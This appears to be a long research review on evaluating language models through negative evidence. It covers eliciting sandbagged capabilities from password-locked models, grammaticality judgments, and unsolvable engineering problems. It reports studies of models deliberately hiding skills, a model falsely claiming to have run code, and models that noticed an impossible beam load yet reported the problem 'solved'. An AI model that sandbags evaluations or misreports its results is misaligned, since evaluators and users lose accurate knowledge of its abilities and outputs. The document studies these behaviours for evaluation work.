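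Models that were not trained to hide a skill have the same difficulty. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, found that weaker models gained about 2% more from demonstrations than from reinforcement learning, while stronger models gained more from reinforcement learning. The weaker models produced too few correct answers to learn from. If a model never produced a correct answer during reinforcement learning, its failure afterward is therefore weak evidence that it cannot do the task.

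### Prompting compared with training

*The Elicitation Game*, by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared several methods of eliciting hidden skills from models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), the comparison found that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden skills, but only fine-tuning worked for programming. It also found that steering, which adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

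In their own experiments, Le and colleagues fine-tuned eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. Average recovery ranged from 90% to 103%. They also built a harder type of lock, introduced in *The Elicitation Game*, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% against it. The password still restored nearly the full score, so the skill was still there. An evaluator without the password would have seen fine-tuning fail on a model that could do the task.

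Prompting is even less predictable. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer MMLU questions incorrectly, then tried to restore their performance either by putting five correctly answered examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning on four examples. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs, reported with their standard deviations.

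| Model | No elicitation | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 68.1% ± 9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 63.6% ± 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 62.4% ± 7.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% ± 11.6 |

Putting the same examples in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 46 points and lowered Mistral's by 9. Fine-tuning helped all four models, but results varied so much between runs that a single run could be badly misleading. With sixteen examples, Mistral's standard deviation fell to 3.3 points, but its average did not improve.

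Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on two of the original password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. With five examples in the prompt, the models scored 58% and 51%, compared with 39% and 21% after the better of two kinds of fine-tuning. On the versions with the harder lock, fine-tuning gave higher scores, 58% and 34%, compared with 27% and 28% for prompting. The small amount of training data may explain fine-tuning's poor results on the simpler lock, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions.

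Fine-tuning is the better single test when there are enough good examples, but the evidence does not justify relying on it alone. An evaluator who wants to conclude that a skill is missing should try both methods, repeat the training several times and look at the best result. It also helps to run the same procedure on a locked model first. If the procedure cannot recover a skill that the locked model is known to have, its failure on another model is only weak evidence that the skill is missing.

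### Did training reveal the skill or teach it?

Success after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the training may have taught the model a new skill. An evaluator can check whether a locked model already had the skill by entering the password, but with an ordinary model the evaluator sees only a low score before training and a high score after it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, found that outputs alone did not reliably distinguish hidden skill from missing skill, and that training that restored hidden skill sometimes also raised the scores of models that hid nothing.

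A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden skill and an 80% chance that it lacks the skill. Fine-tuning brings out a hidden skill 95% of the time, but it also teaches the skill to 10% of the models that lack it. If the model succeeds after training, the probability that it had the skill all along is

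$$\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.1}\approx 70\%.$$

If training fails to bring out the skill, the probability that the model has a hidden skill drops to about 1.4%. If training teaches the skill to half of the models that lack it, the probability after a success is 32%, so the skill was more likely new than hidden. If training instead finds only half of all hidden skills, there is still a 12% chance after a failure that the model has one. Locked models help to estimate how often training finds a hidden skill, but estimating how often it teaches a new one requires models known to lack the skill.

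*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good demonstrations can teach a model new behaviour, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what the model already does. Demonstrations are therefore better at finding hidden skills, but success after reinforcement learning is often better evidence that the skill was already there. The same distinction arises in the dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

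#### Counting what the model had to learn

One way to distinguish the two cases is to measure how much the model learned from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example. In bits, the loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Let $L$ be the trained model's average loss on new questions. The excess description length of $n$ examples is

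$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L).$$

Two hypothetical models both start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end with a loss of 0.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 87% for the correct answer. The first has a hidden skill and reaches the final loss after one example, so its total excess over that loss is 1.8 bits. The second has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily over 500 examples, with an average excess of 0.9 bits and a total of about 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model learned about 250 times as much.

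*Bits That Count* tested the idea on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new skill to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. A change that small seems unlikely to store a new body of knowledge.

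However, learning a skill from a few examples is not conclusive evidence that the model already had it. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can be enough to identify which of many possible rules applies. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and one answered question is enough for the model to learn which is wanted. One example could also teach a simple procedure. An example that spells out "raspberry" and tallies the r's might give a model a letter-counting method it would not have used otherwise. Fast learning is therefore stronger evidence of hidden knowledge when the task requires many separate facts than when it requires one short method.

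A model may also improve quickly because it has learned the answer format rather than the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself, or converting all answers to a standard form.

#### Unrelated examples and comparison models

As another check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on problems from one subject or level of difficulty and tested them on others. Performance usually recovered about as well as with examples from all subjects, though less consistently on MMLU. This worked even when each subject had its own password. The training examples could hardly have taught the answers in the other subjects, so the models must already have been able to produce most of them.

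Training the models on the weak model's answers also slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks, although it should not have improved anything. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations. Without this check, an evaluator might attribute a gain to the content of the demonstrations when it came from disrupting the lock.

Le and colleagues' method is even less likely to teach the model the skill being tested. They compare a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, and find a few directions in which the two differ. They then set the activity along those directions to its honest value, using the same setting for every question. This closed 94–101% of the gap in the eleven locked models, while the same kind of edit in a random direction closed none of it. Since the edit contains no information about any particular question, it cannot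 have supplied the answers. But the method requires a few cases in which the model is known to answer honestly, and an evaluator of an ordinary model may not have any.

Comparison models give an estimate of how easily training teaches something new. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to look for unwanted behaviours. Gemma 3, for example, expresses distress in some long conversations, while two models of similar size do not. Training on examples of distressed replies, with only 15–25% of the adjustable weights allowed to change, made Gemma express as much distress as full training did, but the same limited training was not enough for the other two models.

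A second test compared several behaviours in one model, Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run code that it has no means of running. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of this behaviour, the model's score reached 64% of its score after full training. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model. When all the adjustable weights were trained, the model could learn every behaviour and the differences disappeared. Unlimited fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model already had a behaviour before the training.

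These experiments test how readily a model does something it can do, so they do not show that the method can distinguish hidden skills from missing ones. The method also failed for one of the five artificial behaviours, which was to leave a task half finished. Even the model trained to behave this way was slow to relearn it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

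A comparison model for a skill must be known to lack that skill, and such models are hard to get. Made-up facts avoid this problem, because no model can have learned them before the experimenter invented them. An experimenter could use a model's speed at learning made-up facts as a baseline for its speed at learning real ones, if the two sets are equally difficult.

### Why an artificial lock may be easier to undo

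A password-locked model can work by a simple switch between two ways of answering. Le and colleagues found signs of such a switch in one of their models. As they moved its internal activity from the locked value toward the honest one, accuracy stayed low, then rose sharply about 60% of the way along and levelled off. A short round of training only has to flip the switch. A model that fails because of an awkward prompt or a rarely used piece of knowledge may have no switch, and the fix could differ from one question to the next.

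Greenblatt and colleagues name two more differences. Their locked models were specially trained in the hidden skill, which probably made it easier to recover than a skill learned incidentally from ordinary text. The weak answers also came from a model trained to imitate the strong version, so some were correct and reinforcement learning could reward them. The researchers consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary elicitation failures.

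In a small experiment on applying a series of simple functions to numbers, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent as models that learned the skill first and the lock afterwards. They did eventually unlock, and the number of demonstrations was still small, but the models in this experiment had only 18 million parameters.

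## Asking models to judge unacceptable sentences

Elicitation can turn some of a model's failures into successes, but the remaining failures are still doubtful negative examples. Linguists get negative examples from people more directly, by asking them which sentences are unacceptable. Researchers have also asked language models this, and have disagreed since 2023 about what the answers mean.

Linguists ask speakers to judge sentences because fluent speech does not show which sentences a speaker would reject. Someone who records conversations for a year may hear "I ate an apple" many times and "I eated an apple" never. But the recordings will also lack most of the sentences the speakers would accept. English speakers recognise "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, though probably nobody had said it before Chomsky made it up in 1957. The recordings are positive examples in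 Gold's sense, so they fit both a grammar that excludes "eated" and a larger one that allows it. A speaker's judgment of "I eated an apple" distinguishes between the two grammars.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Since rejections mean little without the rate of false alarms, psychologists record two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of bad sentences that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of good sentences that the judge rejects. From these they calculate

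$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.9)\approx1.28$.

The formulas assume each sentence gives the judge an impression of wrongness, and that the judge rejects the sentence if this impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions vary, but on average they are stronger for bad sentences. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions for good and bad sentences. It is zero for a judge who cannot tell good from bad. The response bias $c$ describes the threshold. It is zero for a judge equally ready to accept and to reject, and positive for one reluctant to reject.

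Suppose two models judge equal numbers of good and bad sentences.

| | Accepts good | Accepts bad | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 60% |
| Model B | 65% | 35% | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 | 65% |

Model A looks far better than model B on good sentences alone, but B is more accurate on good and bad sentences together. The two models are almost equally sensitive. A is less accurate only because its threshold for rejecting a sentence is so high, and with a neutral threshold it would also score about 65%.

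### Near-chance judgments in three early models

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, gave a test of this kind to three OpenAI models, now long out of date (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the ChatGPT of February 2023). The 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covered eight grammatical phenomena. One was plural attraction, where the verb wrongly agrees with a nearby plural noun instead of its subject, as in "the key to the cabinets are rusty". Another was centre embedding, where one clause is inside another. "The book that the editor who the firm hired was late" is ungrammatical because it lacks a verb for the editor.

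The models answered the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. They were right 56–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 74.7% of their answers were yes. The shares of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that each model accepted can be calculated from its accuracy and its share of yes answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Yes answers | Accepts good | Accepts bad | $d'$ |
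|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% | 0.47 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% | 0.45 |

The second model resembles model A. It accepted nearly every good sentence and most of the bad ones, and it had the lowest accuracy of the three but was no less sensitive than the others. Dentella and colleagues also calculated sensitivity for each phenomenon and found no difference between the models. All three had a low $d'$ as well as a bias, so even with a neutral threshold they would have been right only about 59–63% of the time.

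Repeating the question did not help, because repetition makes a model's usual verdict clearer whether or not that verdict is right. On average, almost two of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the majority. Taking the majority answer removes much of this random variation, but it increased the bias toward yes, raising the share of yes answers to 85%.

Eighty native English speakers judged the same sentences. They did about as well as the models on the acceptable sentences and far better on the unacceptable ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models could not recognise the limits of the language they write. They found this especially striking because training on human feedback gives models some negative examples, while children rarely have their grammar systematically corrected. But human raters mostly compare whole answers, and models seldom write sentences like "I eated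 an apple" for them to mark down, so this training probably contained few negative examples of this kind.

### Comparing probabilities instead of asking

Answering the question that Dentella and colleagues asked takes knowledge of grammar, but also an understanding of what "grammatically correct" means and the ability to apply the idea to a sentence in the prompt. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, avoided the extra demands by comparing probabilities. They wrote a second sentence to form a minimal pair with each of the 80 sentences, and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one.

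On these minimal pairs, the two davinci models scored at or near 100% for every phenomenon except centre embedding, on which the human participants had been right only 47.1% of the time. The lower the probability the models gave a sentence relative to its partner, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

Hu and colleagues also questioned whether Dentella and colleagues were right to label some sentences as errors. Some participants accepted all the sentences with singular "themselves", and 43% accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work". These participants were probably not careless and may speak a variety of English in which the sentences are fine. If so, some of the sentences the test counted as errors are grammatical for those speakers.

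Finally, they repeated the direct question with the wording used for the human participants, with C for correct and N for not correct as the answers. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still performed near chance, so the new wording removed text-davinci-003's bias without making its judgments accurate. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the human participants when scored against the original labels. The sentences were online by then and may have been in the newer models' training data, but the results still showed that near-chance judgment was not a permanent feature of language models.

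*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* had already found that asking a model and measuring its probabilities give different results. It compared the probabilities a model gives "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with those it gives when a prompt asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. Across six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, direct measurements usually did as well as questions or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question looked less like plain continuation. The study concluded that a failure under questioning is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical generalisation.

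A model can also lose track of the grammatical difference between two sentences while reasoning about them. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, paraphrased two sentences before comparing them. The paraphrases kept the meaning but dropped the feature that made one sentence ungrammatical, and the model accepted that sentence. The paper reports the same pattern in other models.

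### How far a bias towards yes or no can be removed

Later work does not support a general bias towards yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a neutral choice between options A and B with a yes/no version of the same question. In English, the yes/no version increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31–203%, depending on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no.

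Newer models still have biases of this kind. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, and found that the form of the question widely affected the answers, but differently in each model. A single "yes" combines a verdict, a preference for the word "yes" and a preference for whichever option comes first. An evaluator can separate these by asking both whether a sentence is grammatical and whether it is ungrammatical, and by swapping the order of the options. A model that answers yes to both questions has given no usable verdict.

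When the bias is a simple preference for one word, an evaluator can often correct for it by calibration. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20% when the prompt contains no sentence, and 70% and 30% when it contains a particular sentence. Dividing the second pair of probabilities by the first gives $0.7/0.8=0.875$ for "yes" and $0.3/0.2=1.5$ for "no", so the corrected verdict is "no". Calibration moves the threshold for accepting a sentence, but it cannot make a model better at telling good sentences from bad ones. On Dentella and colleagues' sentences, it would have made the models reject more bad sentences and more good ones.

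### Why no single threshold works

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the comparison held people and models to different standards. People had judged sentences one at a time, while the models were scored on matched pairs. The researchers argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, close to the accuracy of the models' direct answers. The researchers then repeated the analysis with 13 open models and two sets of sentences, and the best thresholds classified 55–61% of the sentences correctly.

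Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answered that this is what one should expect even from a model that has learned the grammar. They treat a sentence as the result of a message $m$ that someone wants to express and a variable $g$, which is 1 if the person expresses it grammatically and 0 if not. The probability of a sentence $s$ is then

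$$P(s)=\sum_{m,\,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m).$$

They assume that errors are rare, that each message has one grammatical form, and that an ungrammatical sentence is usually a small slip from the nearest grammatical one. For a grammatical sentence $s$ and its ungrammatical partner $s'$, the sum then reduces to

$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(m),\qquad \log P(s')\approx\log P(m)+\log\varepsilon+\log A,$$

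where $\varepsilon$ is the small chance of an error and $A$ is roughly constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the error. Two unrelated sentences express different messages, so this does not work for them.

GPT-2 gives a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people mostly write about one moon. A fair test compares "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges", and "The moons emerge" with "The moons emerges".

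A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an error makes any sentence 1,000 times less probable, and the probabilities of messages follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of six powers of ten. In every minimal pair, the grammatical sentence is more probable. But the average gap between good and bad sentences is three powers of ten, or half a standard deviation, so the best threshold classifies only

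$$\Phi(0.25)\approx60\%$$

of unpaired sentences correctly, where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. A model that never gets a pair wrong can therefore produce the low threshold accuracy that Leivada and colleagues found.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two models for each language. As they predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and less strongly when the sentences differed more in meaning. Differences in probability also correlated with differences in human ratings. This correlation was weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning in English, but not clearly so in Chinese.

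The test of thresholds used English sentences and the models GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. It measured separation by the AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. The AUC is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. None of five scores had an AUC above 75%, even with corrections for sentence length and word frequency, while the models chose the right sentence in about 80% of the minimal pairs.

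The overlap is therefore not evidence for or against a model's grammatical knowledge, since probabilities would also overlap if they ignored grammar completely. The evidence for such knowledge comes from the pairs, but a model that scores 80% on them, where guessing gives 50%, could still have many gaps in its knowledge.

### Surprise at bad grammar and at nonsense

Most minimal-pair tests include only grammatical errors, so they cannot show whether a low probability is specific to grammatical errors. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compares this to judging from a diner's face whether a dish is too salty. If all the bad dishes are too salty, a grimace is a perfect sign of too much salt, but a diner may also grimace at too much oregano.

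They took 50 ordinary sentences and changed the ending of each in four ways. For "John was craving a glass of cold water", the endings were:

- "cold beer", which is grammatical and sensible but a less frequent phrase
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is odd but possible
- "cold laptops", which makes no sense because nobody can drink a laptop.

They then measured how much each change lowered the sentence's probability in eight open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They reasoned that if probability were a specific sign of grammaticality, the ungrammatical ending should lower it most. In all eight models, the ungrammatical ending lowered the probability more than "cold beer" did, but the nonsensical ending lowered it even more. The odd ending had about the same effect as the ungrammatical one in seven models and a larger effect in the eighth.

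These results fit the theory in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* A craving for cold laptops is a very improbable message, so a sentence about one should have a low probability even if its grammar is correct. The theory also gives no reason to expect a grammatical error to lower a sentence's probability more than nonsense does. Leivada and colleagues accept that models assign lower probabilities to ill-formed sentences. They also accept that the claim that models cannot distinguish possible from impossible language needs qualification. By this stage the two sides agreed on most of the facts, but they still disagreed about whether a difference in probability between matched sentences shows knowledge of grammar.

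Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences does show knowledge of a grammatical rule if the pairs are well matched, cover many different words and test the same rule. But the evaluator has to know beforehand which sentence is ungrammatical. One sentence always comes out less probable than the other, even when both are fine, as with "cold water" and "cold beer". Because the comparison only ranks sentences, it cannot supply new examples of ungrammatical ones.

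The better method therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Hu and colleagues are right that a direct question can hide what a model has learned, and they compare asking one to judging a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. But an evaluator who plans to rely on a model's rejections needs to know how accurate they are. Dentella and colleagues measured this accuracy and found that it was low in the models they tested. Direct questions are also the only option when a company withholds its model's probabilities.

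### Grammaticality inside the network

A model might also represent grammaticality separately from probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues looked for such a representation in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters (*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, 2026). They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

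The classifier was trained only on this crude damage, but it also worked on errors that linguists had designed. On unpaired sentences from BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs, its AUC was 71–79%, compared with 58–62% for the models' probabilities. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would correctly classify about 65–72% of sentences using the classifier and 56–59% using probabilities. The classifier did worse than the probabilities on sentences that differed only in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award rather than a battle. Although trained only on English, it also generally did better than the probabilities on sentences in six other languages.

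These results are good evidence that the networks contain information about grammaticality, which their probabilities mix with other things. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) supports this with 25 models. In all of them, the information appeared only from the word where a sentence became ungrammatical. Sensitivity varied widely, and model size accounted for about half of the variation.

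Whether the models use this information is less clear, since a classifier can read things from a network that have little effect on its outputs, as Balogh and Jelasity found with chess. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested for an effect directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features, to find features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences. They then switched these features off. If the features were true error detectors, switching them off should

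1. make ungrammatical sentences more probable,
2. leave grammatical sentences almost unchanged, and
3. change ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

The experiment covered 13 grammatical phenomena in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Switching off the features often made ungrammatical sentences more probable, but it usually affected grammatical sentences too. Only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, met all three conditions with statistically significant results. No set of features worked for all the phenomena.

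The two studies, both from May 2026, are compatible. Wang and colleagues could predict grammaticality fairly well even from small random sets of neurons, which suggests that the information is spread widely through the network. If so, removing a few features would damage other things or leave much of the information in place. Hardy and Padó suggest this explanation and add that their method may have missed the relevant features. Their result is evidence against a simple error detector in small models, but not against grammatical knowledge in general. Neither study tested models close in size to the leading models of 2026.

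### Errors that nobody thought to test

All of these experiments began with errors that the researchers already knew about or could produce by damaging a sentence. A model might also have learned grammatical distinctions that no linguist would think to test. Dunn and Eida illustrate the problem with a speaker who knows 10,000 constructions, patterns such as the passive that pair a form with a meaning. A model that knows 9,000 of them would score 90% on a test of known constructions. It would get the same score if it had also learned 20,000 constructions that do not exist, which would make up more than two-thirds of its grammar.

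Minimal pairs cannot reveal these extra constructions even in principle, because writing a pair requires knowing what the error is. A test of known constructions can only show that a model's grammar is too small.

Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, tried to show that such false constructions exist. They collected 100 sentences for each of five real constructions, such as the passive and the double object ("I give his case some thought"). They then gave GPT-4 six sentences from one of these constructions, with a seventh as an example, and asked it to pick the three that belonged to a construction with an invented name, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction". Because all six sentences had the same real construction, no choice of three could be correct. GPT-4 almost always chose three anyway, and only a handful of times replied that no sentence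 matched.

Dunn and Eida ran 100 such prompts for each combination of five invented names and five real constructions, with different example sentences. GPT-4 grouped the same sentences together 90–95% of the time, whichever name they used. For instance, it separated some passives about tropical cyclones from passives about social change, although linguists analyse them in the same way. They conclude that GPT-4 had "hallucinated" new constructions. They argue that a linguist who believed in the Pristine Exemplar construction would have taken these results as confirmation, so the method has a confirmation bias.

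The consistency is less impressive than it looks. Dunn and Eida do not report how consistent random choices would be, and the figure could be very high. If each prompt contains six of 100 sentences chosen at random, a given pair of sentences appears together in a prompt with probability

$$\frac{6\times5}{100\times99}\approx0.3\%.$$

In 100 prompts, most pairs never appear together, and about 86% of the rest appear together only once. A pair that appears only once cannot be sorted inconsistently, so if such pairs count as consistent, random sorting would also score above 90%.

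GPT-4 may still have sorted the sentences by a real difference, such as topic, length or vocabulary. The task forced it to divide six similar sentences into two groups, and a person given the same task would also look for some difference. Sorting the sentences consistently would show that GPT-4 can notice the difference, but not that it treats the two groups as separate constructions when it reads or writes.

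In a second experiment, Dunn and Eida used Pythia 1.4B, a small open model. They averaged its internal activity over each sentence, used k-means to divide each set of 100 sentences into two clusters, and trained a classifier to predict the cluster from the same averages. The classifier scored 0.93–0.99 out of 1, higher than when distinguishing real constructions (0.79–0.93). But k-means divides points into two clusters with a straight boundary, and the classifier also separates groups with a straight boundary, so it would score well on almost any set of points divided this way, including random ones. The one exception, direct averages for the passive, occurred because k-means had put all the sentences in a single group.

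Neither experiment is good evidence that the models have learned false constructions. The second experiment does support a narrower charge of confirmation bias. Finding that a classifier can separate two groups of sentences reveals little about grammar, because a classifier can separate many groups that have no grammatical meaning. The charge is weaker against tests that use well-controlled minimal pairs, because a model can fail them. Llama-3-70B and GPT-2 chose the wrong sentence in about a fifth of the pairs in Hu and colleagues' tests, so those tests did not simply confirm that the models know English grammar.

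To look for unknown errors, an evaluator could start from a wide range of sentences instead of a list of constructions. Damaging sentences at random, as Wang and colleagues did, produces many errors that no linguist planned, and native speakers could then judge the damaged sentences that a model accepts. But most of these errors would be crude, and a subtle false rule might affect so few sentences that a random search would almost never find any of them.

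## Giving models problems that have no solution

A test might ask for a whole number whose square is 49, then 64, then 81. A program that takes the square root and rounds it to the nearest whole number gets every question right. If the next question uses 50, the program answers 7. A test with only solvable problems cannot distinguish this program from one that recognises when no answer exists.

Unsolvable problems are negative examples with certain labels, unlike failed tasks and disputed sentences. For example, anyone can check that 50 is not a square, because 7² is 49 and 8² is 64. Such problems test whether a model recognises that a question has no answer. Finding out whether it recognises its own limits takes other evidence, because a problem can have an answer that the model cannot find.

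When a model answers an unsolvable problem, the answer alone does not show whether the model was unable to tell that there is no solution or could tell and answered anyway.

### Beams and disks at known distances from a limit

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) separated these explanations with two engineering problems. In the first, a steel beam rests on three supports and carries two loads that increase in proportion to each other. The beam gives way when the loads exceed a certain multiple of their starting values, called the collapse factor. In the second, a turbine disk spins faster and faster in a test and bursts above a certain speed.

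Three of the beam problem's four questions have answers whatever the load. The fourth is how much bending moment remains at the middle support after the loads rise to a given load factor and are then removed. If that factor is above the collapse factor, the beam cannot carry the load, so the question has no answer.

Two programs using different methods calculated each limit $c$. Yang and Wang then chose the stated load or speed $d$ to give a particular margin,

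$$m=\frac{d}{c}-1.$$

A problem is solvable if its margin is negative and impossible if its margin is positive. In the main set, margins ranged from 0.3% to 30% on either side of the limit for beams, and from 0.3% to 6% for disks.

The solvable and impossible problems also had to look alike. In Yang and Wang's earlier study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), the stated load or speed was almost enough to identify the impossible problems, so a model could have rejected them without working out the limit. In the new set, judging by this number alone was about as accurate as guessing at random.

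The prompt did not warn that a problem might be impossible. It asked for the numbers and a single status, "solved" or "cannot solve", for the whole problem. A reply counted as a rejection if the status was "cannot solve" or if a required number was missing. Each model also received ten separate questions that asked only for the limit, and passed a question if its error was less than half the margin of the corresponding problem. The study made 4,860 calls to 12 models in October 2026. These are the main results for seven of the models.

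| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Valid beams solved | Valid disks solved | False alarms | Limits passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20/20 | 18/18 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 9/10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15/20 | 17/18 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2/20 | 17/18 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
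| Opus 5 | 1/20 | 9/18 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0/20 | 5/18 | 19/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 | 9/10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19/20 | 10/18 | 2/20 | 4/18 | 18/38 | 8/10 |

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both solved all 38 solvable problems and passed every limit calculation. But Opus 5 rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams, and accepted 11 of the 12 that were at least 3% beyond collapse. Imprecise arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason, because even the least precise of the 12 models had a median error of only 0.014% when asked for the limit, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation.

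Opus 5.5 also rejected impossible problems in a finer set, with margins as small as 0.01%. In one, the beam collapsed at a factor of 1.68934 and the stated factor was 1.68951. Opus 5.5 wrote that the fourth question had no valid answer and that it was declining the whole problem because the format allowed only one status. Opus 5's failures are therefore not a general limit of language models.

### A reply with both the violation and "solved"

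One beam in the main set collapses at a load factor of about 1.701, but the problem states a factor of 2.211, which is 30% higher. Opus 5 wrote in its reply that the stated load was above the collapse load. It then used the nearest possible state instead, the beam at the point of collapse, and calculated the bending moment that would remain after unloading from there. It gave this number as the answer to the fourth question and set the status to "solved". Software that reads only the status and the numbers would accept a result for a load the beam cannot carry.

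Gemini 3.8 Flash did something similar in a version of the test that also asked for the collapse factor. One span of the beam was $L=4.5$ metres long, with a load of $P=340$ kilonewtons at $a=1.8$ metres from one end and $b=2.7$ metres from the other. The beam yields completely at a bending moment of $M=213.4$ kilonewton-metres. Gemini correctly calculated

$$\lambda_c=\frac{2ML}{abP}=\frac{2\times213.4\times4.5}{1.8\times2.7\times340}\approx1.162.$$

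The stated factor was 1.511. Gemini put 1.162 in its list of answers and reported the problem as solved.

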